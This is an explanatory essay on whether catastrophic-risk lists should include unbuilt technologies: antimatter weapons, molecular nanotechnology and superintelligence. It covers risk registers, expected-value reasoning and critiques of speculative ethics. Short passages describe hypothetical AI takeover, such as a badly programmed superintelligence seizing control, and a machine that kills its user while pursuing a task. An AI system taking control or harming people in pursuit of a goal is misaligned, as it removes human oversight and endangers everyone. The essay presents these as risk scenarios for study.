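# Whether molecular nanotechnology, antimatter weapons and artificial superintelligence belong in catastrophic-risk assessments before they exist

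## What a threat list does, and the ways a technology can fail to exist

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale. Governments, United Nations bodies and academic researchers draw up lists of such risks. Most entries are familiar, such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. Some lists also include technologies that nobody has built, and people who study catastrophe disagree about whether those belong. Antimatter weapons, molecular nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence are useful cases for examining this disagreement because each remains unbuilt for a different reason. They are grouped here for comparison and are not an official category.

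### Catastrophic and existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he applied it to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An academic field grew up around the idea in the early 2000s, as Beard and Torres (2024) recount in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*.

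The U.S. Code defines existential risk more strictly, as only the potential for human extinction, while global catastrophic risk covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The difference from Bostrom's definition of existential risk matters most for superintelligence. If machines took permanent control of human affairs but left everyone alive, Bostrom's definition would cover the outcome, while the statute would class it only as a global catastrophe.

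There is no agreed threshold for how much harm makes a catastrophe global. One common threshold is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. According to *Extinction of the human species*, the Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) point out that cancer and cardiovascular disease meet the lower threshold but don't appear on the usual lists. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. Willis and colleagues infer that people who use the threshold have new, sudden events in mind. They also object that it covers only deaths and monetary damage, and so misses a disaster that kills relatively few people but brings down governments.

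### What an assessment contains

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) maintains a standard vocabulary for risk assessment. Under its definition in *Disaster risk assessment* (2017), an assessor identifies hazards, reviews their technical characteristics (location, intensity, frequency and probability), studies who and what is exposed and vulnerable to them, and evaluates how well people could cope. The essentials for a threat list are a hazard, its likelihood, its impact and a time horizon, which is the period over which the likelihood applies.

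The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) has all of these. Its companion volume, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), explains the scoring. Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then assign it one of five bands of likelihood, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and one of five grades of impact, from minor to catastrophic. For example, a pandemic from an unknown pathogen is rated 5–25% likely and catastrophic in impact, on the assumption that up to half the population falls ill.

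Those percentages mean little without a time horizon. The British register covers the next five years for accidents and natural events, but only the next two for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. The U.S. Code requires expert estimates of cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten. Bostrom measures a risk by its scope, intensity and probability, and sets no time limit. For an unbuilt technology, the choice of horizon alone can decide whether it is included. A machine that no one could build before 2050 has no chance of causing a catastrophe in the next five years, but may have some chance over the next thirty.

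Slow-moving dangers fit this scheme badly, and the UK government assesses them separately. It distinguishes acute risks, which are discrete events such as a flood or a terrorist attack, from chronic risks, which weaken the economy, security or way of life over many years. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, including the evolving impact of AI. Officials updating the main register must also show how those chronic risks contribute to acute events.

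Willis and colleagues also include the quality of the evidence, which matters a good deal for technologies nobody has built. They put the annual chance of a supereruption, the largest class of volcanic explosion, at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 15,000. Over the 30 years in the American statute, that comes to roughly 0.2%, or one in 500. The evidence behind this figure has gaps, but geologists can at least find and date old eruptions. For AI, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling, and they describe the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe as deeply uncertain. They therefore compare six hazards mainly by how each could unfold, what harm it could do and how much is known about it, and give probabilities only where the evidence supports them.

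### Naming, ranking and acting

Arguments about unbuilt technologies often fail to distinguish between naming a hazard, giving it a probability or rank, and spending money or making rules because of it. Someone might agree that a full list of possible catastrophes should include antimatter weapons and still think that no public money should be spent guarding against them.

The American statute treats listing threats, estimating their likelihood and consequence, and recommending legislation as separate tasks. It requires a comprehensive list of potential threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood". It requires separate estimates of likelihood and consequence only for the most concerning threats, and only "where reasonably feasible and credible". Another clause covers recommendations for legislation. An official could therefore lawfully put a technology on the list, decline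 to estimate its likelihood and recommend nothing.

*Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) is the current version of a catalogue that UNDRR compiles with the International Science Council, a body representing scientific organisations. Each of its 281 entries gives a definition, synonyms, a scientific description, typical causes and impacts, and any relevant treaty. The format does not include a likelihood or a rank. Neither is required by the underlying UN definition of a hazard, which covers any "process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause" death, injury, damage or disruption.

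Even a list that only names hazards needs a rule for what to include. UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) sets out three tests. A hazard had to be capable of affecting a community, it had to have measurable components in space and time, and measures had to be available both to prevent it and to respond to it. An earthquake easily passes all three, but a machine that exists only as a proposal may pass only the first, since there is nothing yet to measure and perhaps no known defence. The list also leaves out climate change, because it drives other hazards and is not a single hazard itself. An unbuilt technology's absence from the list should therefore not be read as a finding that it is harmless.

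Different people can carry out the three acts at different times. The Maldives, for example, took hazard names from the UN catalogue but set its own priorities and policy. According to UNDRR and ISC, officials and others there first used the profiles to match local names for hazards with internationally agreed ones. They then used disaster statistics and projections to review which hazards concerned the country most, and that work informed a national strategy for 2024–2030.

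Ranking a risk and acting on it do not always go together. Willis and colleagues can put a number on the risk of a supereruption but know of no credible way to prevent one. They have no such number for AI, but they list measures that could reduce the danger, including human oversight of high-risk decisions and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. The UK government keeps stockpiles and response teams for consequences that many emergencies share, and these would be of some use even in a catastrophe that nobody had named.

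Bostrom did rank the sudden ways humanity might end in his 2002 paper. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, with a catch-all category for the unforeseen further down. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm assertion. He left supervolcanoes off the list because he thought them too unlikely to end humanity. Twenty years later, Congress named them in statute as an example of a catastrophic threat. The two judgements are compatible, because Congress was concerned with harm well short of extinction, but they show how much a threat's place on a list depends on the question its compilers were asking.

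People who have thought about unbuilt technologies tend towards one of three positions. Supporters of listing hold that an assessment should name a dangerous technology before anyone builds it, because the best chance of preventing harm may have passed by the time it exists. Opponents hold that assessors should keep to hazards for which they have evidence, because speculative entries draw attention and money away from harms that are already happening. A middle group wants institutions to monitor such technologies through horizon scanning, a regular review of early signs, but not to score them until there is something to assess.

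### The three technologies

Antimatter consists of particles with the same mass as those of ordinary matter but the opposite charge. When a particle meets its antiparticle, the two destroy each other and release energy. A hypothetical antimatter weapon would keep antimatter away from ordinary matter until its user wanted an explosion, then bring the two together.

Molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing or molecular manufacturing, is proposed machinery that would build objects by placing molecules with atomic precision. It is different from the nanotechnology already on sale, such as the very fine particles in some sunscreens and coatings. Bostrom worried most about a bacterium-sized robot that could copy itself, feed on dirt or other organic matter, and so consume or poison the living world. The accidental version of this scenario is known as grey goo. Bostrom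 thought malicious release was the greater danger, and he also feared an arms race between states that had the technology.

Artificial superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom illustrates the danger with a system that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A list with an entry for "AI" may not cover superintelligence. Willis and colleagues, for example, define AI as computer systems that perform tasks at or near human level, and they focus largely on how such systems could disrupt infrastructure or worsen the risks of nuclear war and pandemics.

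### Four stages of non-existence

To say that a technology does not exist leaves open how far away it is. Four stages cover the range:

1. Forbidden by physics: no device could do what its inventor promises. The perpetual motion machine is the standard case.
2. Allowed by physics, but with no known route: no physical law rules the technology out, yet nobody can describe workable steps from present engineering to a dangerous amount of it.
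3. A route proposed but disputed: someone has described the steps in enough detail for other specialists to examine them, and the specialists disagree about whether they would work.
4. Partly demonstrated and advancing: working systems already do some of what the full technology would do, and newer ones do more.

A stage describes what people believe at a certain date, and they can be mistaken. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the scientists involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, which puts the scenario in the forbidden class. Bostrom nevertheless counts it as an existential risk at the time, because in his view a risk requires only some subjective probability of disaster, given the knowledge then available. He applies the same reasoning to particle accelerators. The disasters that people have imagined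 seem impossible on the best current theories, but physicists run the experiments because they do not fully know what will happen. An assessor who applied the UN catalogue's much stricter tests would want something measurable before adding an entry.

A technology can also move forward or back a stage. A successful experiment may turn a disputed proposal into a partial demonstration. If the critics of a proposed route prove right, the technology returns to the stage where physics allows it but no one knows a way to build it.

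A technology's stage affects which parts of an assessment anyone can complete, though it doesn't directly indicate how much harm the technology could do. Where physics allows a weapon but no one knows how to make it, a physicist may be able to calculate the damage from a given quantity quite exactly, while the estimate of its likelihood over the next five or thirty years stays close to zero or is left blank. When a technology partly works, assessors have trends and incidents to study, but the harm from the finished version may be harder to estimate because it depends on what its builders decide to do. Willis and colleagues make this point about AI, saying that the likelihood of catastrophe depends on human decisions about safety and use.

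Antimatter weapons, molecular nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence are at different stages of development, which later sections describe. An argument that justifies listing one may therefore fail for another.

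## The case for listing technologies that do not yet exist

Supporters of listing make four main arguments. Some justify only listing a technology, while others, if they succeed, would justify ranking it highly or spending money on it. Most appear in some form in Bostrom's 2002 paper, and later writers have developed them and exposed their weak points.

### What past disasters leave out

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes. In a "bang", humanity suddenly goes extinct, by accident or through a deliberate act. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into posthumanity, his term for a far more capable successor to today's humanity. In a "shriek", a posthuman future arrives but is narrow and undesirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things people value.

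Unbuilt technologies appear in more than one class. Accidental grey goo is sixth among the bangs. Superintelligence is listed among the bangs and again among the shrieks, where a badly programmed machine takes over and pursues faulty goals. Antimatter weapons have no entry of their own. All four classes include an entry called "something unforeseen", which comes seventh among the bangs and last in the other three. Bostrom included it because he thought it foolish to assume that people had already imagined every significant risk.

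The reasoning behind such a list runs as follows:

1. A threat list should cover the dangers that may arise in the years ahead.
2. New technologies can create dangers that have no precedent.
3. A list of past kinds of disaster leaves those dangers out.
4. Therefore, compilers should also consider technologies that nobody has built.

History gives the argument some support. Bostrom thought humanity probably faced no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from a very large asteroid or comet impact. Nuclear arsenals changed that within a few decades. *Extinction of the human species* judges it likely that further breakthroughs will make even more devastating weapons possible. Humanity's long survival is some evidence about the risk from natural hazards, but not about the risk from technologies that do not yet exist.

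*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008) includes chapters on nanotechnology and artificial intelligence as examples of "prospective risk analysis", the study of risks that will arise only if certain technologies appear. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from craters and surveys of the sky. No comparable method gives the chance of a serious biological attack by terrorists in the next decade, yet few people would leave bioterrorism off a list for that reason. Bostrom and Ćirković call it "misplaced scientism" to study only the risks that allow rigorous measurement. They see risks as ranging from easier to harder to analyse, with no sharp line between the scientific and the speculative.

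They also see value in studying a danger that turns out to be small, because the finding is useful in itself and other researchers can reuse the method. They therefore warn readers not to treat the number of pages on a risk as a measure of its seriousness.

This argument supports only naming technologies, and it is little help to compilers in choosing which ones, since people can imagine any number of dangerous devices. Bostrom suggests a test when he defends listing the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that someone will shut down. He thought it would be "intellectually dishonest" to leave this out when nobody had refuted the published argument for it. By that standard, a technology belongs on the list if someone has made a serious case that it could cause a catastrophe and nobody has refuted that case.

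### Steering a technology while it is young

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic account of why timing matters, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are and still be able to change the technology. He argued that they can seldom do both at once. Early on, they know too little to justify control, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

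In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) describes Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed how cars worked, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the social effects of mass motoring. Today everyone can see the harms, but changing the car is difficult because so many other technologies depend on it and would have to change too.

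Supporters of listing draw a practical lesson from this history:

1. People can change a technology cheaply before industries and users come to depend on it.
2. By the time its harms are obvious, that dependence makes change slow and expensive.
3. Studying a technology early costs little compared with changing it late.
4. Therefore, assessors should examine dangerous technologies before anyone builds them.

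In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute considered two technologies that did not yet exist: stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. Each might greatly improve human life if it worked and might end civilisation if it failed. Baum thought people should study both technologies now, even though they could decide later whether to launch them. Because experts disagreed so widely about when AGI would arrive, he thought it was "not at all too early" to assess which systems people should launch.

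Baum also saw a Collingridge problem developing. Giving up the computer hardware and narrower AI that might lead to AGI would reduce the danger, but the economy already relied on them heavily. However, he did not think every unbuilt technology belonged on a list of dangers. He judged, for example, that neither practical fusion power nor space colonies posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

Only half of Collingridge's dilemma favours early assessment. If nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is young, early study may produce nothing useful. Collingridge himself thought attempts to predict the consequences would fail. He advised people to make decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep several technical options open. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

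Croy found a gap in that advice. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it, and so could not have known which design would be cheapest to correct. Even choosing flexible options therefore requires some ability to predict. Croy thinks people often have it. In 1990, for example, they could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car.

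The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* supports this view with evidence from some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. A new technology often does harm in a familiar way. Regulators can work out what a pollutant will do without fully understanding the new process that emits it, because even disruptive inventions don't change chemistry. Regulators have had more trouble when the cause of harm was itself new, when the danger depended on how people and governments responded, or when the technology was a loose and expanding set of capabilities. By this measure, the effects of an antimatter weapon would be fairly easy to foresee, while those of superintelligence would be among the hardest.

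The argument from timing therefore supports listing a technology and taking inexpensive action, such as funding research and keeping alternatives available. It gives little support for ranking the technology against pandemics or nuclear war, because assessors usually lack the information to compare them while the technology is still easy to steer.

### When defences take longer than the warning lasts

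Societies have learned to manage most dangers by trial and error. After an epidemic or an industrial accident, the survivors change their rules and equipment. Bostrom points out that this method is useless against extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Some preparation has to come first, and for certain technologies it may have to start very early:

1. Attackers could build some weapons sooner than anyone could build a defence.
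2. Once one group has such a weapon, others will soon acquire it.
3. A single use could be catastrophic, so nobody can count on learning from the first attack.
4. Therefore, work on defences should begin before the weapon exists, and someone must identify the danger before that work can begin.

Molecular nanotechnology is Bostrom's main example. He judged that a destructive self-copying robot would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, which he pictured as a kind of immune system made of machines. There would be a "period of vulnerability" after the robot became possible and before the defence was ready. Governments would struggle to police the technology because, unlike nuclear weapons, the robots would need no rare isotopes or large, conspicuous factories. If most of the research was in the open literature, other laboratories might quickly catch up with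 the first one.

Bostrom's remedy is "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For instance, governments would promote vaccines and sensors while trying to delay new biological weapons. He also wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could help people develop defences faster and so shorten the period of vulnerability, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. An assessor who examined either technology alone would miss this question of order. Bostrom and Ćirković similarly argue for studying large risks together, because a precaution against one may increase another.

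Bostrom extended the argument to military force. He thought that if a country refused to regulate a technology that could destroy the biosphere, other states might have to attack that country first. They could not wait for a demonstration of the danger, "because it might itself be the end". But his conditions were demanding. A laboratory would already have built a general-purpose molecular assembler, and experts could predict that dangerous robots would be much easier to make than a reliable defence. Nobody had such a machine in 2002, so his argument gave no reason to attack anyone then.

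The argument does support naming the technology and starting research on defences. Even this depends on judging that attack will outpace defence, which is hard to do for machines that nobody has fully designed. Engineers may also be unable to plan a defence against a weapon if they do not know how it works. And a correct warning may change nothing. Bostrom notes that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it still happened.

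### Large stakes and small probabilities

The most ambitious argument concerns ranking. It holds that a very unlikely catastrophe can matter more than a likely but limited one:

1. The seriousness of a risk depends on both its probability and the harm it would do.
2. Some unbuilt technologies could kill billions of people.
3. Their probability is not so low that it cancels out the scale of the harm.
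4. Therefore, they deserve more attention than some likelier but smaller dangers.

The usual way to combine probability and harm is to multiply them. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance that a technology kills everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. At 1 in a billion, the figure is 8. The last column of the table assumes that a research programme could cut the probability by one hundredth of its value.

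| Probability of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Expected deaths the programme prevents |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 800,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 80 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 0.08 |

The physicist Adrian Kent used the same arithmetic in a dispute about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Kent (2025), in *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures*, recalls that colleagues resisted the elementary point that showing the probability was below 2 in 100,000 still allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths. His very rough figure rises to 10 trillion if future generations count too.

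Weighing risks by multiplying probability by the number of deaths is morally controversial. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die. Each amounts to one expected death, but there may be moral reasons to consider one worse than the other. This objection does not necessarily help opponents of listing, because advocates of precaution would give the large, improbable accident more weight than multiplication gives it.

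A more serious problem is that supporters need a defensible minimum probability to show that a risk is pressing. An upper limit can at most show that it is tolerable. If experts can say only that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, for example, the expected toll could be anything from zero to 800,000 deaths, and nobody could say whether the technology deserved priority over a danger with 10,000 expected deaths.

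One possible source of a lower limit is the chance that reassuring experts are wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

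Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument, a thousand times the report's estimate. Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of error is, if anything, optimistic. They cite a statistical study suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American designers expected 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

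The formula is a good reason not to assign a technology zero risk just because an expert argues that it is impossible, but it does not provide a trustworthy number to use instead. Ord and colleagues concede that the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails is the hardest quantity to estimate, and their figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. They used this uncertainty to call for more safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, before it ran. That request made sense because physicists were about to switch the collider on, but an unbuilt technology may have no operator who could provide the analysis.

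In *Small Theories and Large Risks* (2012), the astronomer Milan Ćirković considers scientific theories that are probably false but would make a catastrophe likely if true. For example, a theory with a 1% chance of being true that implies a 50% chance of disaster adds 0.5 percentage points to the total risk. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* observes that scientists often dismiss hypotheses with a 1% chance of being correct. This is sensible in everyday research, since they would otherwise waste most of their time, but it is a poor rule for assessing catastrophes.

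The proposed route to molecular nanotechnology may be a case of this kind, since an assessor could think it will probably fail and still worry about what would follow if it worked. Ćirković believes such cases are more common than people assume, but he offers no simple method for handling them, so an assessor still has to explain why they give the unlikely theory a 1% chance rather than one in a billion.

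### Pascal's mugging

If tiny probabilities can matter when the stakes are large enough, an inventive person could seemingly put any horror at the top of a threat list. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", a name that Kent credits to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the usual story, a stranger demands money and threatens an enormous harm if the victim refuses. The victim might put the chance that the threat is real at 1 in 10²⁰. The stranger can then threaten 10³⁰ lives, which makes 10 billion expected deaths, more than the number of people now alive. If the victim lowers the probability further, the stranger can offset the change by threatening more lives.

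Limiting the stakes removes much of the problem. If an assessor counts only people alive today, no catastrophe can kill more than about 8 billion, and any probability below 1 in 8 billion gives less than one expected death. Ord and colleagues used only the living population in their collider calculation, although they thought the loss of all future generations might well be the greater harm. The mugging becomes a problem again when assessors count future people without limit. Kent therefore asks for an upper limit on the impact as well as a lower limit on the probability.

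Ord and colleagues reply to a version of the objection that uses dropping a pencil as the imagined danger. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. But without a "plausible mechanism" by which it could, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two expected losses cancel out. They no longer cancel out when there is a physical mechanism. For example, building a machine that copies itself using organic matter could do more damage than not building it, and specialists can examine each step in the process.

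A mechanism shows how harm could happen but not how often it would. Kent therefore also wants assessors to search for other hypotheses with an equal or greater product of probability and impact, so that a danger does not get priority merely because someone thought of it first. Even then, there may be no natural cut-off below which a risk is too small to consider. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), Kent thought it unlikely that people would ever agree on one, such as 1 in 10²⁰.

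Bostrom would deny that his case depends on tiny probabilities. His subjective view in 2002 was that it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and he thought that even 1% would justify serious attention. If he is right, research on existential risk as a whole is nothing like paying Pascal's mugger. However, his estimate covers every danger on his list, including the unforeseen ones, so it doesn't set a minimum for any single technology.

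The argument from large stakes can therefore justify naming a technology, ranking it above known dangers, or spending money on it, but each step adds a requirement. Naming it requires only a credible mechanism. Ranking it above known dangers also requires a defensible minimum probability, and spending money on it further requires some reason to think the money would reduce the risk.

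## The case against listing them

Opponents of listing worry about what happens when respected people discuss the harm an unbuilt technology could do before anyone has shown that it can work. They don't usually deny that the harm could be terrible. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, gave this worry its best-known form in *If and Then* (2007). He was writing mainly about "human enhancement", meaning technologies that would give people much longer lives, new senses or faster minds, but he made the same complaint about forecasts of molecular manufacturing and intelligent machines. The physicist Richard Jones discussed the argument sympathetically in *Against nanoethics*, and Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, used it to criticize the academic field of nanotechnology ethics.

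### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann criticises a habit of reasoning that starts from a conditional claim. For example, if people could ever halt ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann accepts this claim, which does not imply that such a treatment is coming.

A trend often makes a speculative "if" look settled. In 2002, totally immobilised patients with electrodes in their brains could spell out words on a computer at 2 bits a minute. Four years later they could manage 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces noted that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. The minutes did not claim that the trend would continue, but they did not question it either. Sometimes people treat the existence of a prediction as evidence for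 it. Nordmann cites a newspaper article that called routine brain implants within 30 years anything but far-fetched, on the grounds that scientists were already debating them.

Once readers stop noticing the "if", they treat the second half of the sentence as a present problem. In the ageing example, they come to see anyone who doubts that the research will succeed soon as complicit in murder, and they think the research has a moral claim to public support that no experimental result has justified. Jones gives a similar example for molecular nanotechnology, in which "if it is possible" leads to "then we must prepare for an age of global abundance", and people start to discuss how to reorganise the economy.

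A threat list could mislead its readers. It is reasonable to say that grey goo would be catastrophic if anyone could build the machines for it, but an official who sees it listed between pandemics and nuclear war may conclude that such machines are coming.

Nordmann thinks people stop doubting partly because they confuse what is physically possible with what engineers can build. In a 2006 essay, Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictured the world of 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the possibility that such machines would exist within 50 years. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was reversing the burden of proof by treating the lack of proof that something is impossible as reason enough to take it seriously. He preferred how people had approached global warming. They first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least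 highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and only then looked for remedies.

Nordmann is right, as a point of logic, that uncertainty about whether AI would arrive did not make its arrival likely. But Bostrom had asked people only to consider the possibility, and AI has since advanced so far that his advice looks sound. A reader who followed Nordmann in 2007 would have set aside both intelligent machines and molecular manufacturing, although only the first has since come much closer. Nordmann's criticism is a reason to examine the "if", but it gives no way to know the result in advance.

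Compilers can partly answer the objection by stating the doubt in the entry itself, for example that physics allows a weapon but nobody knows how to make it. Nordmann also suggests separating reasonable extrapolations from idle ones by looking at the visions that guide research that is already funded. Superintelligence easily passes that test because large companies are trying to build it.

Nordmann also argues that people cannot judge whether an enhanced humanity would be better, because they cannot intelligibly imagine themselves as something other than what they are. This argument does not apply to catastrophes, because people can judge mass death without imagining themselves as something else.

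### Limited attention and money

Nordmann describes ethical concern as a scarce resource that people should not waste on "incredible futures". Nordmann and Rip thought this was already happening. In 2003 researchers at the University of Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology lagged behind the science. By 2009 the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, but much of this work dealt with remote prospects such as devices that could read thoughts. Ethicists paid far less attention to deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter a patient's moods and personality.

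In *Speculative Ethics*, King, Whitaker and Jones (2011) also complain that grey goo probably took up attention that ethicists could have given to the toxicity of nanomaterials, though they offer no measurement. (This Jones is the bioethicist Gareth Jones, not the physicist.)

The usual argument for listing technologies that don't yet exist is that worrying needlessly does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this leaves out what the people doing the worrying would have achieved by working on something else.

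The philosopher Rebecca Roache gave a fuller answer in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She thought speculation was the wrong thing to criticise, because ordinary moral thinking is full of possible events that never happen, and people have to judge which futures would be good or bad before they can steer towards one and away from another. In her view, the amount of value at stake matters, not whether a problem already exists. King and colleagues examine three of her examples, two of which concern the use of limited resources.

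The first is antibiotic resistance. Roache points out that doctors could still treat resistant infections with other drugs, so a rule of working only on current problems would exclude the danger that every antibiotic might one day fail. King and colleagues answer that resistance was already killing people. Across 31 studies published between 1980 and 2000, patients with methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* were significantly more likely to die than similar patients whose infections responded to the drug. They still concede her main point, since people would be right to prepare for total resistance even if nobody had yet died of it.

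In the second example, a child is trapped in a cave and rescuers will probably not find the child alive. Most people think the rescuers should try anyway. King and colleagues change the case so that several children are lost in different caves and there are too few rescuers. It then seems reasonable to start where the chance of success is greatest.

Their version works because every cave holds one child. Suppose instead that rescuers have a 90% chance of saving one child in the first cave and a 5% chance of saving a hundred in the second. Going to the second cave saves five children on average, compared with 0.9 for the first. People who want to list unbuilt technologies believe they face this kind of choice. The dispute then depends on whether the 5% is a real estimate or a guess, which Roache's appeal to value cannot settle.

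Roache therefore argues successfully against any rule that confines assessors to present problems. She does not show which distant dangers deserve their time, and she accepts that some are too speculative to pursue. King and colleagues similarly give speculation a legitimate role but prefer current and imminent problems unless someone can show a good reason to look further ahead.

Early work can also pay off when the forecasts behind it are wrong. The Human Genome Project spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. King and colleagues credit that work with useful guidelines and legislation, although genetic medicine arrived much more slowly than its promoters expected. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011) draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue, similarly, that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise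 overlook.

Merely naming a technology takes up little of anyone's time, so the objection from scarcity bears mainly on ranking and spending.

### Evidence from AI

Critics have pressed the displacement objection hardest against warnings about AI. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best direct test of whether such talk makes the public care less about present problems.

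The researchers ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them uniform.

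Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising AI's perceived capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table gives the headlines' effect on views of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The values in the last column are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

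| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests displacement. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed significance after adjustment, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The third study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with at most a small drop. In every group in that study, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing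 immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget present harms, but much weaker evidence about how money is allocated. Participants rated each danger separately and could rate all of them highly, whereas a minister or foundation with a fixed budget must take from one programme to fund another. The participants were also members of the public who had just read five headlines, not officials who had spent years reading threat assessments. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking the study to show that the distraction claim is simply untrue. Hoes herself, quoted by the University of Zurich, concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

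Evidence of how warnings about extinction affect funding and official time is patchy. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Three months later the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, however, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Neither fact shows what funders and ministers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

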